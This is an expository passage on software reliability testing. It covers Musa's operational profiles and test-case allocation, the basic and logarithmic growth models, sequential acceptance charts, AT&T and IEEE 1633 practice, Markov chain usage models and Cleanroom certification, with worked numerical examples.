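Williams calculates the number of test cases for Fone Follower from code size, staff time and budget. At eight new test cases per thousand lines of code, 80,000 lines need 640. The staff have 1,800 hours and each test case takes three hours to prepare, so they can prepare 600. The $200,000 budget would pay for 800 at $250 each. The team takes the smaller of the two practical limits, 600, and regards it as close enough to 640. This calculation doesn't involve a confidence level, unlike the one that gives 4,603 as the number of failure-free demands needed to support a failure probability below 0.001.

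The team then divides 500 test cases for the base version of the service according to the profile. Fax calls have a share of 0.17, so they receive 85 cases. Within an operation, testers divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, sets of inputs they expect the program to process in the same way, and choose among the classes with equal probability. For a fax call, one class is the set of forwarding numbers in the local calling area.

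Equal probability within an operation is convenient, but the tests then follow actual use only down to the level of operations. Suppose fax calls have three classes (local, long-distance and international), 1 percent of real faxes are international, and 3 percent of international faxes fail while all others work. Customers will see a failure probability of 0.0003 for fax calls. Tests divided equally among the classes will give about 0.01, over 30 times higher. If the failures were in local faxes instead, the tests would underestimate the failure probability. A team that wants a failure rate for customers should weight the classes by use or make them separate operations.

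Testers prepare each test case once but can run it many times. In the load test, which imitates field conditions, they run cases at random times, choosing operations according to the profile and returning each case to the pool after use. A few hundred cases can therefore produce many thousands of runs. Repeated runs may expose faults that depend on timing, traffic or stored data, because these differ from run to run. But they will not expose a fault that affects only a forwarding number that is in none of the 85 fax cases.

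### Rare operations that matter

Recovery from a hardware failure accounts for one in a million operations, so its proportional share of 500 test cases is 0.0005, which rounds to zero. But if recovery fails, every subscriber may lose service. Musa's course defines a critical operation as one whose success adds great value and whose failure severely affects human life, cost or the system's ability to do its job.

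The course deals with such operations by giving them a stricter target. The whole system may have 100 failures per million calls, but recovery may have only 0.025. The ratio of the two, 100 / 0.025 = 4,000, is the acceleration factor for the operation, and testers multiply its allocation by this factor:

500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases

Every operation should have at least one test case, so adding and deleting subscribers each get one, which brings the total to 504. If the budget doesn't cover the extra cases, the team can reduce the other allocations proportionally.

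Two test cases are too few to show that recovery meets its target, and their number depends on a figure of 0.025 that someone had to choose. CSIAC describes a more thorough approach for systems that must be extremely reliable. The team writes a separate profile for the critical operations and tests them against their own target. With either approach, testers use the shares p_k to correct the overall failure rate for the extra runs, as in Brown and Lipow's method.

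### Does proportional effort give the best program?

Musa claimed in 1993 that if a company has to stop testing early, testing guided by the profile will have made the software as reliable as was practically achievable in the time. Williams supports a similar claim with a small example. A program has two operations, A with 90 percent of use and B with 10 percent. Each contains 10 faults, and each fault takes an hour to find and fix. Dividing 10 hours equally leaves five faults in each operation, for a total weighted by use of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. Dividing the hours in proportion to use leaves one fault in A and nine in B, for a weighted total of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

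This is a large improvement, but spending all 10 hours on A would do better. It would leave no faults in A and ten in B, for a weighted total of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Each hour spent on A reduces the weighted total nine times as much as an hour spent on B, so on these assumptions the team should not start on B until A has no faults left. Real faults become harder to find as they become fewer, which is a reason to move some effort to B earlier. The best division depends on how quickly this happens, which can't be determined from the profile. Proportional effort seems to be a sensible default, much better than treating all operations alike.

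Musa also recommended using the profile for decisions outside testing. A company can put the most-used operations in a quick first release and leave the others for later, or drop operations that would cost more over the product's life than they are worth. A first release of Fone Follower, for example, might omit some of the paging options. These decisions also require information about how critical each operation is, because the release could hardly omit recovery from hardware failure, even though that operation has the smallest share of use.

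### Later changes to the method

Customers differ in what they have installed as well as in what they do with it. A 50-phone office and a 5,000-phone hospital might make calls in the same proportions and still put very different demands on the program. Reproducing every customer would require more test set-ups than any company could afford. Juhlin addressed this problem at Bell Laboratories in Denver in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (1992), which appeared about five months before Musa's article. Juhlin divided the operational profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile to reduce the wide variation among customers to a set of test environments that a commercial project could build.

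For example, three typical configurations and four typical patterns of use give 12 possible environments, and the company might build the four that cover most of its customers. Juhlin required the environments to imitate actual customers closely, but how closely is a matter of judgment. A customer who falls between two environments may have a failure rate different from both.

A list of operations also leaves out the data they work on. A database may answer a query correctly from a table with a hundred rows but run out of memory on one with a hundred million, even though both queries belong to the same operation. In 2004 researchers argued that operations alone do not adequately represent the use of most industrial software, and they proposed an extended profile that also describes the data and its structure. A team using Musa's original method could get some of the same benefit by making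 table size an environmental variable. With the extended profile, the team has to consider data every time, but it also has more shares to estimate, and customers may be unwilling to let a supplier examine their data.

So many variants of this kind accumulated that a 2014 survey of the field focused on what an operational profile is and what it contains. A reader comparing two published profiles should check whether each covers only operations or also configurations and data.

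### What the team still has to decide

Two careful teams could follow Musa's method for the same product and produce different profiles. They might disagree about whether a forty-person conference is a different operation from a three-person one. Under the rule about 100 lines of code, the two are the same operation if they run the same code, but if large conferences fail more often, it is better to separate them. Teams often don't know which conferences fail more until testing has begun, which is one reason to revise the profile as the project goes on.

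The team must also decide how much misuse to include. CSIAC's definition of a profile covers misuse as well as use, and ordinary users do enter wrong numbers and hang up halfway through. A business case is unlikely to include an estimate of how often they will make these mistakes. If the team leaves them out, its tests will cover only error-free use.

Perhaps the most important decision is whose use the profile should describe. If the maker of the earlier telephone program combined customers A and B into one profile, with equal numbers of demands from each, it would measure a failure probability of about 0.0013, nearly five times customer A's figure and little more than half of customer B's. CSIAC notes that different market segments may need different profiles. The team can usually keep the same list of operations, but for each segment it has to find the rates, recalculate the probabilities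 and run a separate set of tests. A company with hundreds of customers can't do this for all of them, so some will receive a failure rate measured on a pattern of use unlike their own.

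## Testing to a failure target at AT&T and in IEEE 1633

Testers use the profile to choose what to run, but they also need to know when to stop. Musa's method therefore sets a failure intensity objective, the highest failure intensity the customer will accept. The team tests according to the profile, repairs the faults it finds, and releases the program when its estimated failure intensity is comfortably below the objective.

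### Setting the objective

Customers don't care which part of a system caused a failure, so the team starts with a target for the whole system. In Williams's example, the target for the call-forwarding service Fone Follower is 200 failures per million calls. The US telephone network accounts for 95 of these, the operating system for 4 and the hardware for 1, which leaves 100 for the software the team is writing. The Japanese version runs on a different network, so the number left for its software may be different.

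Musa recommends choosing the overall figure by comparing customer satisfaction with measured failure intensity for a similar product, and by looking at what competitors achieve. For Musa and Ackerman, the best objective is the one with the lowest total cost over the product's life. A stricter objective makes testing more expensive, while a looser one increases spending on repairs and warranty payments after delivery. The total depends on how much customers will use the product, so the team also needs the usage estimates behind the profile at this stage.

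Reviews and fault tolerance can reduce failure intensity alongside testing. Williams describes a very reliable system whose failure intensity has to fall by a factor of 29,000 from what it would be without reviews or fault tolerance. Early system testing is expected to reduce it by a factor of 8, and reviews of the requirements, design and code by a factor of 2 each. Together these give a factor of 64, so further testing and fault tolerance must supply another factor of about 453.

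After allocating test cases by the profile, the team divides test time among versions of the product, taking into account each version's share of use, how much it differs from the base product and how risky it seems. The load test usually takes most of the test time.

### Two models of improvement under repair

A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failures seen while programmers repair faults, then extrapolates the curve. Testers record the execution time before each failure. On a large system, they may have to estimate this time by counting commands and multiplying by the average processor time per command. Testers don't count repeats of a failure that occur before programmers have repaired the fault.

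Let τ be the execution time so far, μ(τ) the expected number of failures by then, and λ(τ) the failure intensity at that moment. Musa's basic model assumes that all faults are equally likely to cause failures, so each repair lowers the failure intensity by the same amount on average. If λ₀ is the failure intensity at the start and ν₀ is the number of failures that unlimited testing would produce, then

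μ(τ) = ν₀(1 − e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀))

λ(τ) = λ₀e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀)

The Musa-Okumoto logarithmic model assumes that some faults cause failures much more often than others. Testers tend to find those faults first, so early repairs help more than later ones. Each failure and repair lowers the failure intensity by roughly a fixed proportion φ, which gives

μ(τ) = (1/φ) ln(λ₀φτ + 1)

λ(τ) = λ₀/(λ₀φτ + 1)

Suppose a program starts at 10 failures per processor hour. In the basic model, let ν₀ be 100, so each repair removes 0.1 failures per processor hour. In the logarithmic model, let φ be 0.02, so each repair removes about 2 percent of the remaining failure intensity.

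| | Basic model | Logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first 10 hours | 63 | 55 |
| Failure intensity after 10 hours | 3.7 per hour | 3.3 per hour |
| Time to reach 1 failure per hour | 23 hours | 45 hours |
| Time to reach 0.1 failures per hour | 46 hours | 495 hours |

After 10 hours the difference between the two models could be due to chance, but their estimates of the time needed to reach 0.1 failures per hour differ by a factor of more than ten. Early test data may therefore fit both models well without showing which one to use for planning. According to Williams, the basic model tends to underestimate failure intensity and the logarithmic model to overestimate it. Williams recommends the basic model only when the product is stable, the objective is very strict and the test period is long.

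In an example from Musa and Ackerman, testers had seen 98 failures in 11.03 processor hours. The basic model estimated an eventual total of 105 failures and a current failure intensity of 0.85 per hour, with an upper 95 percent confidence limit of 1.47. It predicted that the program would reach its objective after 4.93 more hours and five more failures. The article gives that objective as 0.05 failures per hour, but the predictions fit an objective of about 0.25. By the same formula, reaching 0.05 would take about 11.5 more hours.

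The example also includes a test compression factor of two. Musa and Ackerman assumed that testing produced failures twice as fast as normal use because testers avoided repeating similar tests, so they halved the failure intensity seen in testing. This correction is reasonable if the tests speed up failures from every fault by about the same amount, but tests that concentrate on unusual inputs probably speed up some failures much more than others.

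### Where the models need the right profile

Musa and Ackerman's formulas require the operational profile to stay the same during testing. To predict what customers will see, the test profile must also match the customers'. In the basic model, λ₀/ν₀ is the average rate at which one fault causes failures under the test profile. In the logarithmic model, λ₀ and φ both depend on which faults the tests trigger often. Musa and Ackerman consider the logarithmic model particularly suitable for a very uneven profile, in which a few operations account for most of the use.

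The curve can fit the test failures well even when the test profile does not match actual use. Suppose testers of the telephone program never set up a conference call. Faults in conference calling will cause no failures during testing, and the estimated failure intensity may fall almost to zero. Customer B, for whom conference calls make up 20 percent of demands, could run into those faults on the first day. A later section covers experiments that measured how a wrong profile affects growth models.

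A change of profile during testing is easier to notice. Musa tracks the ratio of estimated failure intensity to the objective, and for Fone Follower this ratio starts at nearly 16. If it later rises substantially, programmers may have changed the product, or testers may have started choosing operations in different proportions, which can raise the estimate even if the program is no worse.

The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of defence systems, concludes that software growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting future reliability. Its main reason is that repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so reliability does not improve steadily. It also criticises the models for depending heavily on time and neglecting conditions in the field. Musa's two models allow for imperfect repairs, but in both, reliability still improves smoothly on average. It seems safer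 to use them to monitor a test in progress than to predict far ahead, especially since the two models differed so much at 0.1 failures per hour.

### Deciding whether to release

In theory the team could release the program when the ratio reaches 1. Musa waits until it falls to 0.5, to allow for error in the estimate. In Musa and Ackerman's example, the upper 95 percent limit was about 1.7 times the best estimate, so a factor of two would have covered the statistical error, but not a difference in use as large as the one between customers A and B.

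The team must also resolve serious failures and complete essential documentation. Williams adds that other versions of the product should have ratios not much above 0.5, and that the product should pass any rehearsal of the customer's acceptance test. If the release date arrives first, the team can postpone some features, work longer hours, or reconsider the balance between reliability, cost and delivery date.

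Growth models help little with failures that testers almost never see. In Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues' *Reliability Measurement* (1992), an article based on a panel of practitioners, James Yu of AT&T points out that serious failures such as outages seldom occur in testing. A program can therefore meet its overall failure target while testers know very little about its risk of an outage.

### The acceptance chart

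A buyer testing a finished component usually can't repair it, and only needs to decide whether to accept or reject it. Musa and Ackerman recommend that buyer and supplier agree on an operational profile, run tests drawn at random from it, and plot each failure on a chart with three regions: accept, reject and continue testing. The horizontal axis is the amount of testing multiplied by the failure intensity objective. On this scale, a program that exactly meets the objective fails once per unit on average.

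In the usual form of this test, the boundaries come from comparing a program that just meets the objective with one that fails twice as often. If there have been n failures by point x on the scale, that record is 2ⁿe^(−x) times as likely for the worse program as for the better one. To keep the risk of either wrong decision at about 10 percent, testers accept the program if this ratio falls to 1/9 and reject it if the ratio reaches 9. The rules are then approximately:

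- accept when x ≥ 2.20 + 0.69n
- reject when x ≤ 0.69n − 2.20

Musa gives an example with an objective of 4 failures per million calls, the same as the operating system's allowance in Williams's budget. Failures occur after 187,500, 312,500 and 1,250,000 calls. Multiplied by the objective, these counts become 0.75, 1.25 and 5. Testing continues after the first two failures. The third value is above 4.28, the acceptance boundary for three failures, so the buyer accepts the component.

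By these formulas, the buyer could have accepted the component before the third failure. With two failures the acceptance boundary is 3.58, which the test reached after about 896,000 calls. A component with no failures would pass after about 549,000 calls, and one that failed four times in the first 143,000 would be rejected. The 10 percent risk applies to components that fail at the objective rate or at twice that rate. A component that fails at about 1.4 times the objective rate has a roughly even chance of acceptance.

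### Comparing the estimate with field data

After delivery, the supplier can check whether customers see the failure intensity predicted from the tests. Musa and Ackerman suggest building a usage meter into the product to count commands or transactions. Customers would report the count regularly and whenever something failed. The supplier would also have to encourage them to report minor failures, because unreported failures make the measured failure intensity too low.

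Dennis Christenson of AT&T made such a comparison in *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988), which applied the logarithmic model to large telephone exchanges with several million lines of code. Musa and Ackerman report that the proportion φ was nearly constant from one release to the next. Christenson estimated λ₀ for a new release from failures in 13 weeks of beta testing, then predicted its failures over two years in the field. The predicted failure intensity for the first release was at most 13 percent too high over the two years, and for the second it was 5 percent too high after one year.

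These predictions are impressive, but they don't test whether a laboratory can reproduce customers' use. Christenson's data consisted of new problems reported by customers, so the profile came from the customers' own use. By contrast, the failure rates of the Hewlett-Packard terminals described earlier were very different in testing and in the field, perhaps partly because the engineers assumed that customers used every feature equally.

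### AT&T's adoption and the DEFINITY figures

AT&T approved software reliability engineering as a Best Current Practice in May 1991. According to Musa's *Software reliability-engineered testing*, a practice typically needed eight to ten projects with documented benefits that were large relative to its cost. Two boards of senior managers then examined it, and about 70 project managers reviewed software reliability engineering. AT&T approved only five of the 30 practices proposed in 1991. Because the requirement was a set number of successful projects, approval doesn't show how many others tried the practice and gained little.

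The best-known success was DEFINITY, a telephone exchange that AT&T sold to organisations for use on their own premises. *Why SRE?* (1999), a slide from Musa's teaching material, lists four results for the international version:

- customers reported one tenth as many problems
- the system test period was half as long
- total development time fell by 30 percent
- there were no serious service outages in two years of use

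The slide gives no figure for maintenance costs, though fewer reported problems presumably reduced them. It also doesn't include the name of the release or project used for comparison, or whether the tenfold reduction is adjusted for the number of customers. Two years without a serious outage is a good record, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many exchanges were in use and how often earlier ones had serious outages.

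AT&T also changed how it developed DEFINITY. *A software reliability engineering success story* (Jensen, 1995) describes several quality initiatives on the product over five years, including incremental development and statistical testing based on operational profiles. Jensen, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reports higher customer satisfaction with quality and lower development and testing costs. Incremental development could have contributed to all of these results, for example by exposing design mistakes earlier. The figures are good evidence that DEFINITY improved while AT&T was using profiles, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the profiles.

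Motorola's results raise the same difficulty. Ralph Brettschneider, another member of the 1992 panel, credited reliability measurement "plus other initiatives" with reducing reported defects per thousand lines of released code a hundredfold over four years. That is also a measure of faults rather than failures.

### What IEEE 1633 asks for

IEEE 1633 is guidance on software reliability from IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. The earlier of the two editions considered here came out in June 2008. Its replacement, the *Recommended Practice on Software Reliability* (2016), has 261 pages and covers reliability processes, prediction models, growth models and tools. IEEE approved it in September 2016 and published it in January 2017. It authorised another revision in November 2022, but still listed that revision as a draft in June 2026.

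In the 2016 edition's procedure, the operational profile comes in during planning, when the team characterises the software system. At this stage the team also identifies the separate pieces of software in the system, decides which ones the reliability work will cover, and defines what counts as a failure for that system, since no single definition suits every product. Testing and growth modelling come later, so a team that followed this order would have thought about use before calculating a failure rate.

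IEEE 1633 is a "recommended practice", IEEE's label for a document that sets out preferred procedures. A project has to follow them only if a contract, a regulator or its own management demands it. Teams using the 2016 edition are also supposed to tailor the work to their role, their development process and how critical the software is. The edition classifies some tasks as essential, others as typical and others as project-specific. A buyer who knows only that a team "used IEEE 1633" therefore can't tell how closely the team's test profile matched the buyer's use.

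A team may need a prediction before it has tests or a profile to draw them from. An annex to the 2008 edition bases such early predictions on the development process, on the grounds that a more thorough process produces code with fewer faults. This can help managers compare plans, but it is a poor substitute for a profile, because it would predict the same failure rate for customers A and B. If a profile is merely uncertain, Williams's advice to start with expert estimates and replace them with recorded use seems better, because the estimates at least make explicit the pattern of use behind the failure rate.

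### How much industry uses profiles, and why many teams don't

Musa described software reliability engineering as widespread, and cited a late-1997 survey in which Microsoft had applied it in half of its software development groups, including those for Windows NT and Word. The reported benefits were better test coverage, better estimates of how much testing was needed, useful release criteria and better specification reviews, but they did not include a measured fall in customers' failure rates. A group could also have counted as using the practice without building a detailed profile.

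Use spread beyond AT&T. In *Software reliability engineering study of a large-scale telecommunications software system*, Carman, Dolinsky and colleagues describe methods they selected for use at Bellcore, the research company shared by the regional US telephone companies. But telecommunications companies had unusually good records of what their customers did, so their experience may not show how easily other industries could build profiles.

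Observers with less at stake saw little general adoption. A paper in the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes testing based on statistical models of use and reports that it was not widely used. Frankl and colleagues, mentioned earlier, made the same assessment. Neither source gives a percentage, and both are from the late 1990s, so they don't show how common operational profiles are now.

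Some of the objections came from practitioners who supported the method. William Everett, who helped AT&T projects adopt it, told the 1992 panel that the theory was ready to use. His major difficulties had been understanding how customers used software and setting up suitable test environments. Brettschneider thought collecting good data would be the hardest part. He considered confidence intervals around reliability predictions almost worthless, because an interval that allowed for every source of variation would be too wide to be useful.

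Musa replied to concerns about cost that the practice was cheap and had only a minor effect on schedules. He recommended adopting it in stages, so a team could learn one part before adding the next. Musa and Ackerman also argued that defining failures and estimating use would improve the requirements, even if the reliability figure was not exact. They answered the complaint that execution time was hard to measure by saying that logs, processor hours or counts of commands would do. These replies are reasonable for a company that already keeps such records, but a new product may have none.

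Changing use is a harder problem, because a profile that is right at release can be wrong a year later. Williams, following Musa, recommends building the product to record how customers use it, then using the measured profile to plan the next release. This helps future customers more than those using the current version.

In Musa's five-level scheme for adopting the practice, teams at levels two to four estimate their profiles, and only teams at level five measure them in the field. A level-four team measures failure intensity in the field, so it could discover that a prediction was wrong. But without a record of how customers used the software, it would struggle to tell whether a bad profile or a bad growth model caused the error.

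## Markov chain usage models and Cleanroom certification

Musa's kind of profile records each operation's share of use but not the order in which people perform the operations. Suppose the hypothetical telephone program drops the line when someone sets up forwarding during a conference call. Staff at one firm set up forwarding first thing in the morning, while staff at another do it during conferences. The two firms could have identical operational profiles, but only the second would see the failure. The same problem arises wherever one request affects the next, including in conversations with language models.

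A team that knows about this interaction can list "set up forwarding during a conference" as a separate operation. Usually the team doesn't know which interactions cause failures, and there are too many to list. Fone Follower's 11 operations form 121 ordered pairs and 1,331 ordered triples.

A usage model describes order more compactly. It is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each possible move from one state to another. The states are stages of use, such as the screen a user is looking at, and the probability of the next move depends only on the current state. Testers start at the first state and choose each move at random, according to the probabilities, until they reach the exit. This produces a whole session, which counts as one demand.

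### How often a session reaches each state

Suppose an editing program has two screens, Menu and Edit. From Menu, users go to Edit with probability 0.6 and exit with probability 0.4. From Edit, they return to Menu with probability 0.7 or start another edit with probability 0.3, which counts as a new visit to Edit. Let m and e be the expected numbers of visits to Menu and Edit in one session. Every session starts with a visit to Menu, and 70 percent of visits to Edit lead to another, so

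m = 1 + 0.7e

e = 0.6m + 0.3e

The equation for e gives 0.7e = 0.6m. Substituting this into the equation for m gives m = 1 + 0.6m, so m is 2.5 and e is 2.14.

Now suppose users edit more often, going from Menu to Edit with probability 0.8 and exiting with probability 0.2. Nothing else changes.

| | Exit probability 0.4 | Exit probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to Menu | 2.5 | 5 |
| Expected visits to Edit | 2.14 | 5.71 |
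| Edit's share of all visits | 46% | 53% |
| Chance that a session includes any editing | 60% | 80% |

Exposure to a fault in Edit grows 2.7 times, so a customer who counts failures per session, or per working day with a fixed number of sessions, will see 2.7 times as many. A list of shares would hide most of this increase. Edit's share of visits, and with it the number of failures per visit, rises by only about 16 percent because sessions get longer and visits to Menu increase too.

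That factor applies when each visit to Edit has a separate chance of triggering the fault. If instead Edit fails only on certain files, and users work on one file throughout a session, then someone with a bad file will see a failure on the first edit, and further visits add no risk. The chance of a failure in a session is then the chance that the file is bad multiplied by the chance that the session includes any editing. The chance of editing rises from 60 to 80 percent, so the chance of a failure rises by only a third.

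### Building a chain for a real interface

The method took shape at the University of Tennessee. Whittaker's doctoral dissertation, *Markov chain techniques for software testing and reliability analysis* (1992), modelled both usage and testing as Markov chains. Whittaker and Jesse Poore, one of the dissertation's supervisors, published an account of usage chains in 1993, and *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Whittaker and Thomason, 1994) worked through a complete example.

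Their example program has a menu with five items: select a project, enter data, analyse data, print a report and exit. Users move a cursor with the arrow keys and press Enter to choose an item. The middle three items do nothing until the user has selected a project. The effect of pressing Enter therefore depends on both the cursor's position and whether the user has selected a project, which gives 5 × 2 = 10 states. Four more states represent the screens behind the menu items, and two represent the program before it starts and after it ends, for a total of 16.

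As a rule, the state should include any fact that affects which inputs are possible or how likely they are. Each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so teams have a reason to leave some out. In the model of the editing program, users at Menu exit with probability 0.4 whether they have made no edits or ten. Real users are probably more likely to leave once they have done some work. The team could represent this by splitting Menu into two states, one for users who have made edits and one for those who haven't.

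The best source of probabilities is a record of sessions with a prototype or an earlier version. Testers match each recorded input to a move in the chain, count how often each move occurs, and divide by the total number of moves out of the same state. If there are no records, Whittaker and Thomason suggest treating all moves out of a state as equally likely. This is still an assumption about users, and it may or may not be accurate. In the editing program it gives an average of two visits to Edit per session, which is close to the correct figure for the original users but only about a third of that for the keener ones.

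Before running any tests, testers can use the chain to calculate properties such as the average session length. With probabilities estimated from recorded use, the average session in the menu example has 20.1 inputs, with a standard deviation of 15.8. Session length matters because some automated test equipment limits the number of inputs in a test. If sessions are too long for the equipment, Whittaker and Thomason recommend changing the probabilities. But the tests then represent a different group of users, and any failure rate calculated from them applies to that group.

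Testers can also estimate how long it will take to cover the chain. At five seconds per input, a typical session takes 105 seconds. Whittaker and Thomason estimate that testers need 12 sessions, or 21 minutes, to reach every state and 36 sessions, or 63 minutes, to make every possible move. Two series of randomly generated sessions took 40 and 26 sessions to include every move. Walton and Poore make clear in *Measuring complexity and coverage of software specifications* that this is coverage of the usage model, not of the code. An hour of testing could therefore cover every move in the chain and still leave some of the code unexecuted.

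### Comparing the tests with the usage model

During testing, the team builds a second chain from the results. This testing chain starts as a copy of the usage chain with every count set to zero. Each session adds one to the count for every move it contains, and dividing each count by its state's total gives a probability. When the program fails, testers insert a failure state at that point in the session. From there the chain leads to the end of the session if the program has stopped, or to the next state if it can continue. After a repair, they start a new testing chain for the new version, though they can also keep a cumulative one as a history of the project.

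If nothing fails, the testing chain becomes more and more like the usage chain. Whittaker and Thomason measure the remaining difference with a quantity called the discriminant:

D(U,T) = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / p̂ᵢⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the long-run share of steps that the usage chain U spends in state i, pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from i to j in U, and p̂ᵢⱼ is the corresponding proportion in the testing chain T. D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is undefined until the tests have made every possible move at least once, because p̂ᵢⱼ is zero for any move not yet made.

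If half the test visits to Menu in the editing program led to Edit instead of the intended 60 percent, and the tests otherwise matched the chain, D would be 0.013 with base-2 logarithms. If the proportions were right but one visit to Edit in 50 ended in a failure, D would be 0.011. It would fall to 0.001 if testers reached 500 visits to Edit without another failure. A failure therefore keeps D high until many more sessions have passed without another. The team stops testing when D is below a chosen threshold and has hardly changed for a long time. Whittaker and Thomason advise watching the trend, because a single session with unusual moves can raise D even when nothing fails.

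A low D shows that the tests resemble the usage model, but it is weak evidence that failures are rare. To estimate reliability, Whittaker and Thomason calculate the chance that a session drawn from the testing chain avoids every failure state. If there have been no failures, the calculated chance is 1, however few sessions the testers have run. By the zero-failure calculation described earlier, 40 failure-free sessions show only that fewer than about 11 percent of sessions fail, at 99 percent confidence. It seems best to use D to check that the tests are representative, and a confidence bound to decide how many sessions are enough.

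The comparison also can't reveal a mistake in the usage model. If the team sets the probability of moving from Menu to Edit at 0.6 when it is really 0.8, D may fall almost to zero even though the test sessions visit Edit less than 40 percent as often as real sessions do.

### From visits to reliability

A usage chain can predict a failure rate if the team knows how often each part of the program fails. In one such model, published by R. C. Cheung in 1980, the states are modules of the program, and each module i has a reliability rᵢ, the probability that it works correctly on one visit. The probabilities of moving between modules depend on what users ask for. A run succeeds if it gets from the first module to the end without a failure.

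Treat Menu and Edit as modules, and suppose that Menu always works but Edit fails on one visit in 1,000. Let s be the chance that a session now at Menu will end without a failure, and t the same chance for a session just entering Edit. Then

s = 0.4 + 0.6t

t = 0.999(0.7s + 0.3t)

Solving these gives s = 0.9979, so about 0.21 percent of sessions fail. With the keener users, 0.57 percent fail. Because failures are rare, both figures are very close to the expected number of visits to Edit multiplied by 0.001. If Edit failed on 5 percent of visits, the session failure rates would be 9.5 and 21.9 percent. The second rate would be only 2.3 times the first, because failures would end many sessions before the user could return to Edit.

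Engineers can use the model to see which module most needs improvement. *Planning and Certifying Software* recommends planning a program's reliability in advance, much as hardware engineers give each component its own reliability budget. However, Cheung's model treats every visit to a module as an independent chance of failure, so it would be too pessimistic about the program that fails only on certain files.

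The same mathematics gives the effect of a small error in the usage probabilities. Suppose the true probability of moving from Menu to Edit is higher than the estimate by a small amount δ, and the exit probability is lower by δ. A session visits Menu 2.5 times on average, and a user who has just arrived at Edit will visit it 3.57 times before the session ends, counting that arrival. A user who exits will not visit it again. The expected number of visits to Edit therefore rises by about

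2.5 × (3.57 − 0) × δ = 8.9δ

In any chain of this type, the change equals δ times the expected number of visits to the state where users choose, times the difference that the choice makes to later visits. An error of 0.01 in the probability changes the number of visits to Edit by about 4 percent. If the team estimated the probability from 250 recorded departures from Menu, or roughly 100 sessions, its standard error is 0.031. The standard error for visits to Edit is then 0.28, or 13 percent, which is fairly large for a chain with only two probabilities to estimate.

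*Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes* (2007) extends this analysis to many independent changes at once and uses it to convert uncertainty about the usage profile into uncertainty about the predicted reliability. A formula based on small changes is quick to calculate but can be inaccurate when the change is large. If the probability of editing increases by 0.2, the formula above predicts 3.9 visits to Edit, while the correct figure is 5.7. For large changes, it is safer to solve the chain again with the new probabilities.

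### Cleanroom development

Whittaker designed the usage chain for Cleanroom, a development process from IBM. In *Cleanroom Software Development*, Dyer and Mills (1981) chose the name by analogy with the controls that keep defects out of advanced hardware during manufacture. Cleanroom's best-known and most disputed rule is that programmers do not run their own code.

*Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes a process in which the specification states both what the software must do and how often users will do each thing. Developers write the program in increments, typically of 5,000 to 15,000 lines. In group inspections, they argue mathematically that each branch and loop does what the specification requires, and they simplify the program if the argument is difficult. These inspections replace unit testing, which means running each small part separately to find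 its faults. Separate testers then run the increment for the first time, using random tests drawn from expected use, and send any failures back to the developers.

Mills (1993), in *Zero-Defect Software*, calls unit testing the most error-prone activity in software development. He argues that a programmer fixing a failed test will change the code until that particular output is right, and may break something else. Mills estimates that at least 15 percent of fixes introduce a new and deeper fault. This estimate comes from Adams's work on large IBM products already in customers' hands, so it is much less convincing as evidence about programmers who test a short function the day they write it.

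### The certification model

Every repair creates a new version of the program, and testers may run each version for only a short time before the next repair. The certification model of Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986), in *Certifying the reliability of software*, combines the results from successive versions to estimate the mean time to failure (MTTF) at release. After c changes,

MTTF = M × Rᶜ

where M is the mean time to failure at the start of testing and R is the factor by which each change improves it, on average. If M is 2 hours and R is 1.2, the mean time to failure is about 12 hours after 10 changes and 77 hours after 20. An R below 1 would mean that the repairs were making the program worse. The Musa-Okumoto growth model makes a similar assumption.

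Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, log MTTF = log M + c log R, which testers can fit to the times between failures. *Cleanroom certification model* (Currit, 1983) proposed a least-squares method for estimating the parameters and compared it with the more common maximum likelihood method. The times between failures are very noisy, whichever method is used. Even if the mean time to failure is exactly 10 hours and failures occur at random, about one interval in ten will be shorter than half an hour or longer than 30 hours. Small errors in R also compound with each change. If R is really 1.15 in the example above, the MTTF after 20 changes is 33 hours instead of 77.

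Mills and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can know whether M and R are exactly right, and they recommended that the supplier and the customer adopt the formula as part of their contract. They compared this to certifying a bank's net worth, which accountants calculate from the facts by an agreed procedure. An agreed formula can settle whether the supplier has met the contract, but the customer may still see a different failure rate in use.

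By 1993, Mills favoured a stricter rule, under which any failure invalidates the certification and testers start again after the repair without using the earlier results. They no longer need to assume anything about how much repairs help, but they have to run many more tests on the final version. Mills also allowed for rare but very important inputs. Testers can put such an input in its own group and always test it, much as Musa gives critical operations extra test cases.

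### Results from IBM, Maryland and NASA

Mills and colleagues report on three projects: an IBM product for restructuring Cobol programs (40,000 lines), a helicopter flight program for the US Air Force (35,000 lines) and a planning system for NASA (45,000 lines). Developers found more than 90 percent of the defects before anyone ran the code, compared with the usual 60 percent. The first 20,000 lines of the Cobol product had 53 errors in testing, or 2.7 per thousand lines. Productivity was at least as good as on ordinary projects. But most of these figures are counts of faults rather than failures.

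An early project gives a better comparison because its developers used both approaches. They verified about half of the product's functions by reasoning and debugged the rest in the usual way. The verified half had a quarter of the errors and fewer than 10 percent of the severe failures, and correcting its errors took about a fifth as long. However, the verified half may have been easier to write, or better programmers may have worked on it.

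Mills also gives examples of software that ran without an observed failure. One is a 25,000-line program that controlled a network for the 1980 US census for ten months, and another is a 65,000-line program in an IBM typewriter with millions of users. Mills credits their success to verification, combined in the typewriter's case with extensive testing, and does not mention random tests drawn from a usage model. These examples are therefore better evidence for careful design than for this method of certification.

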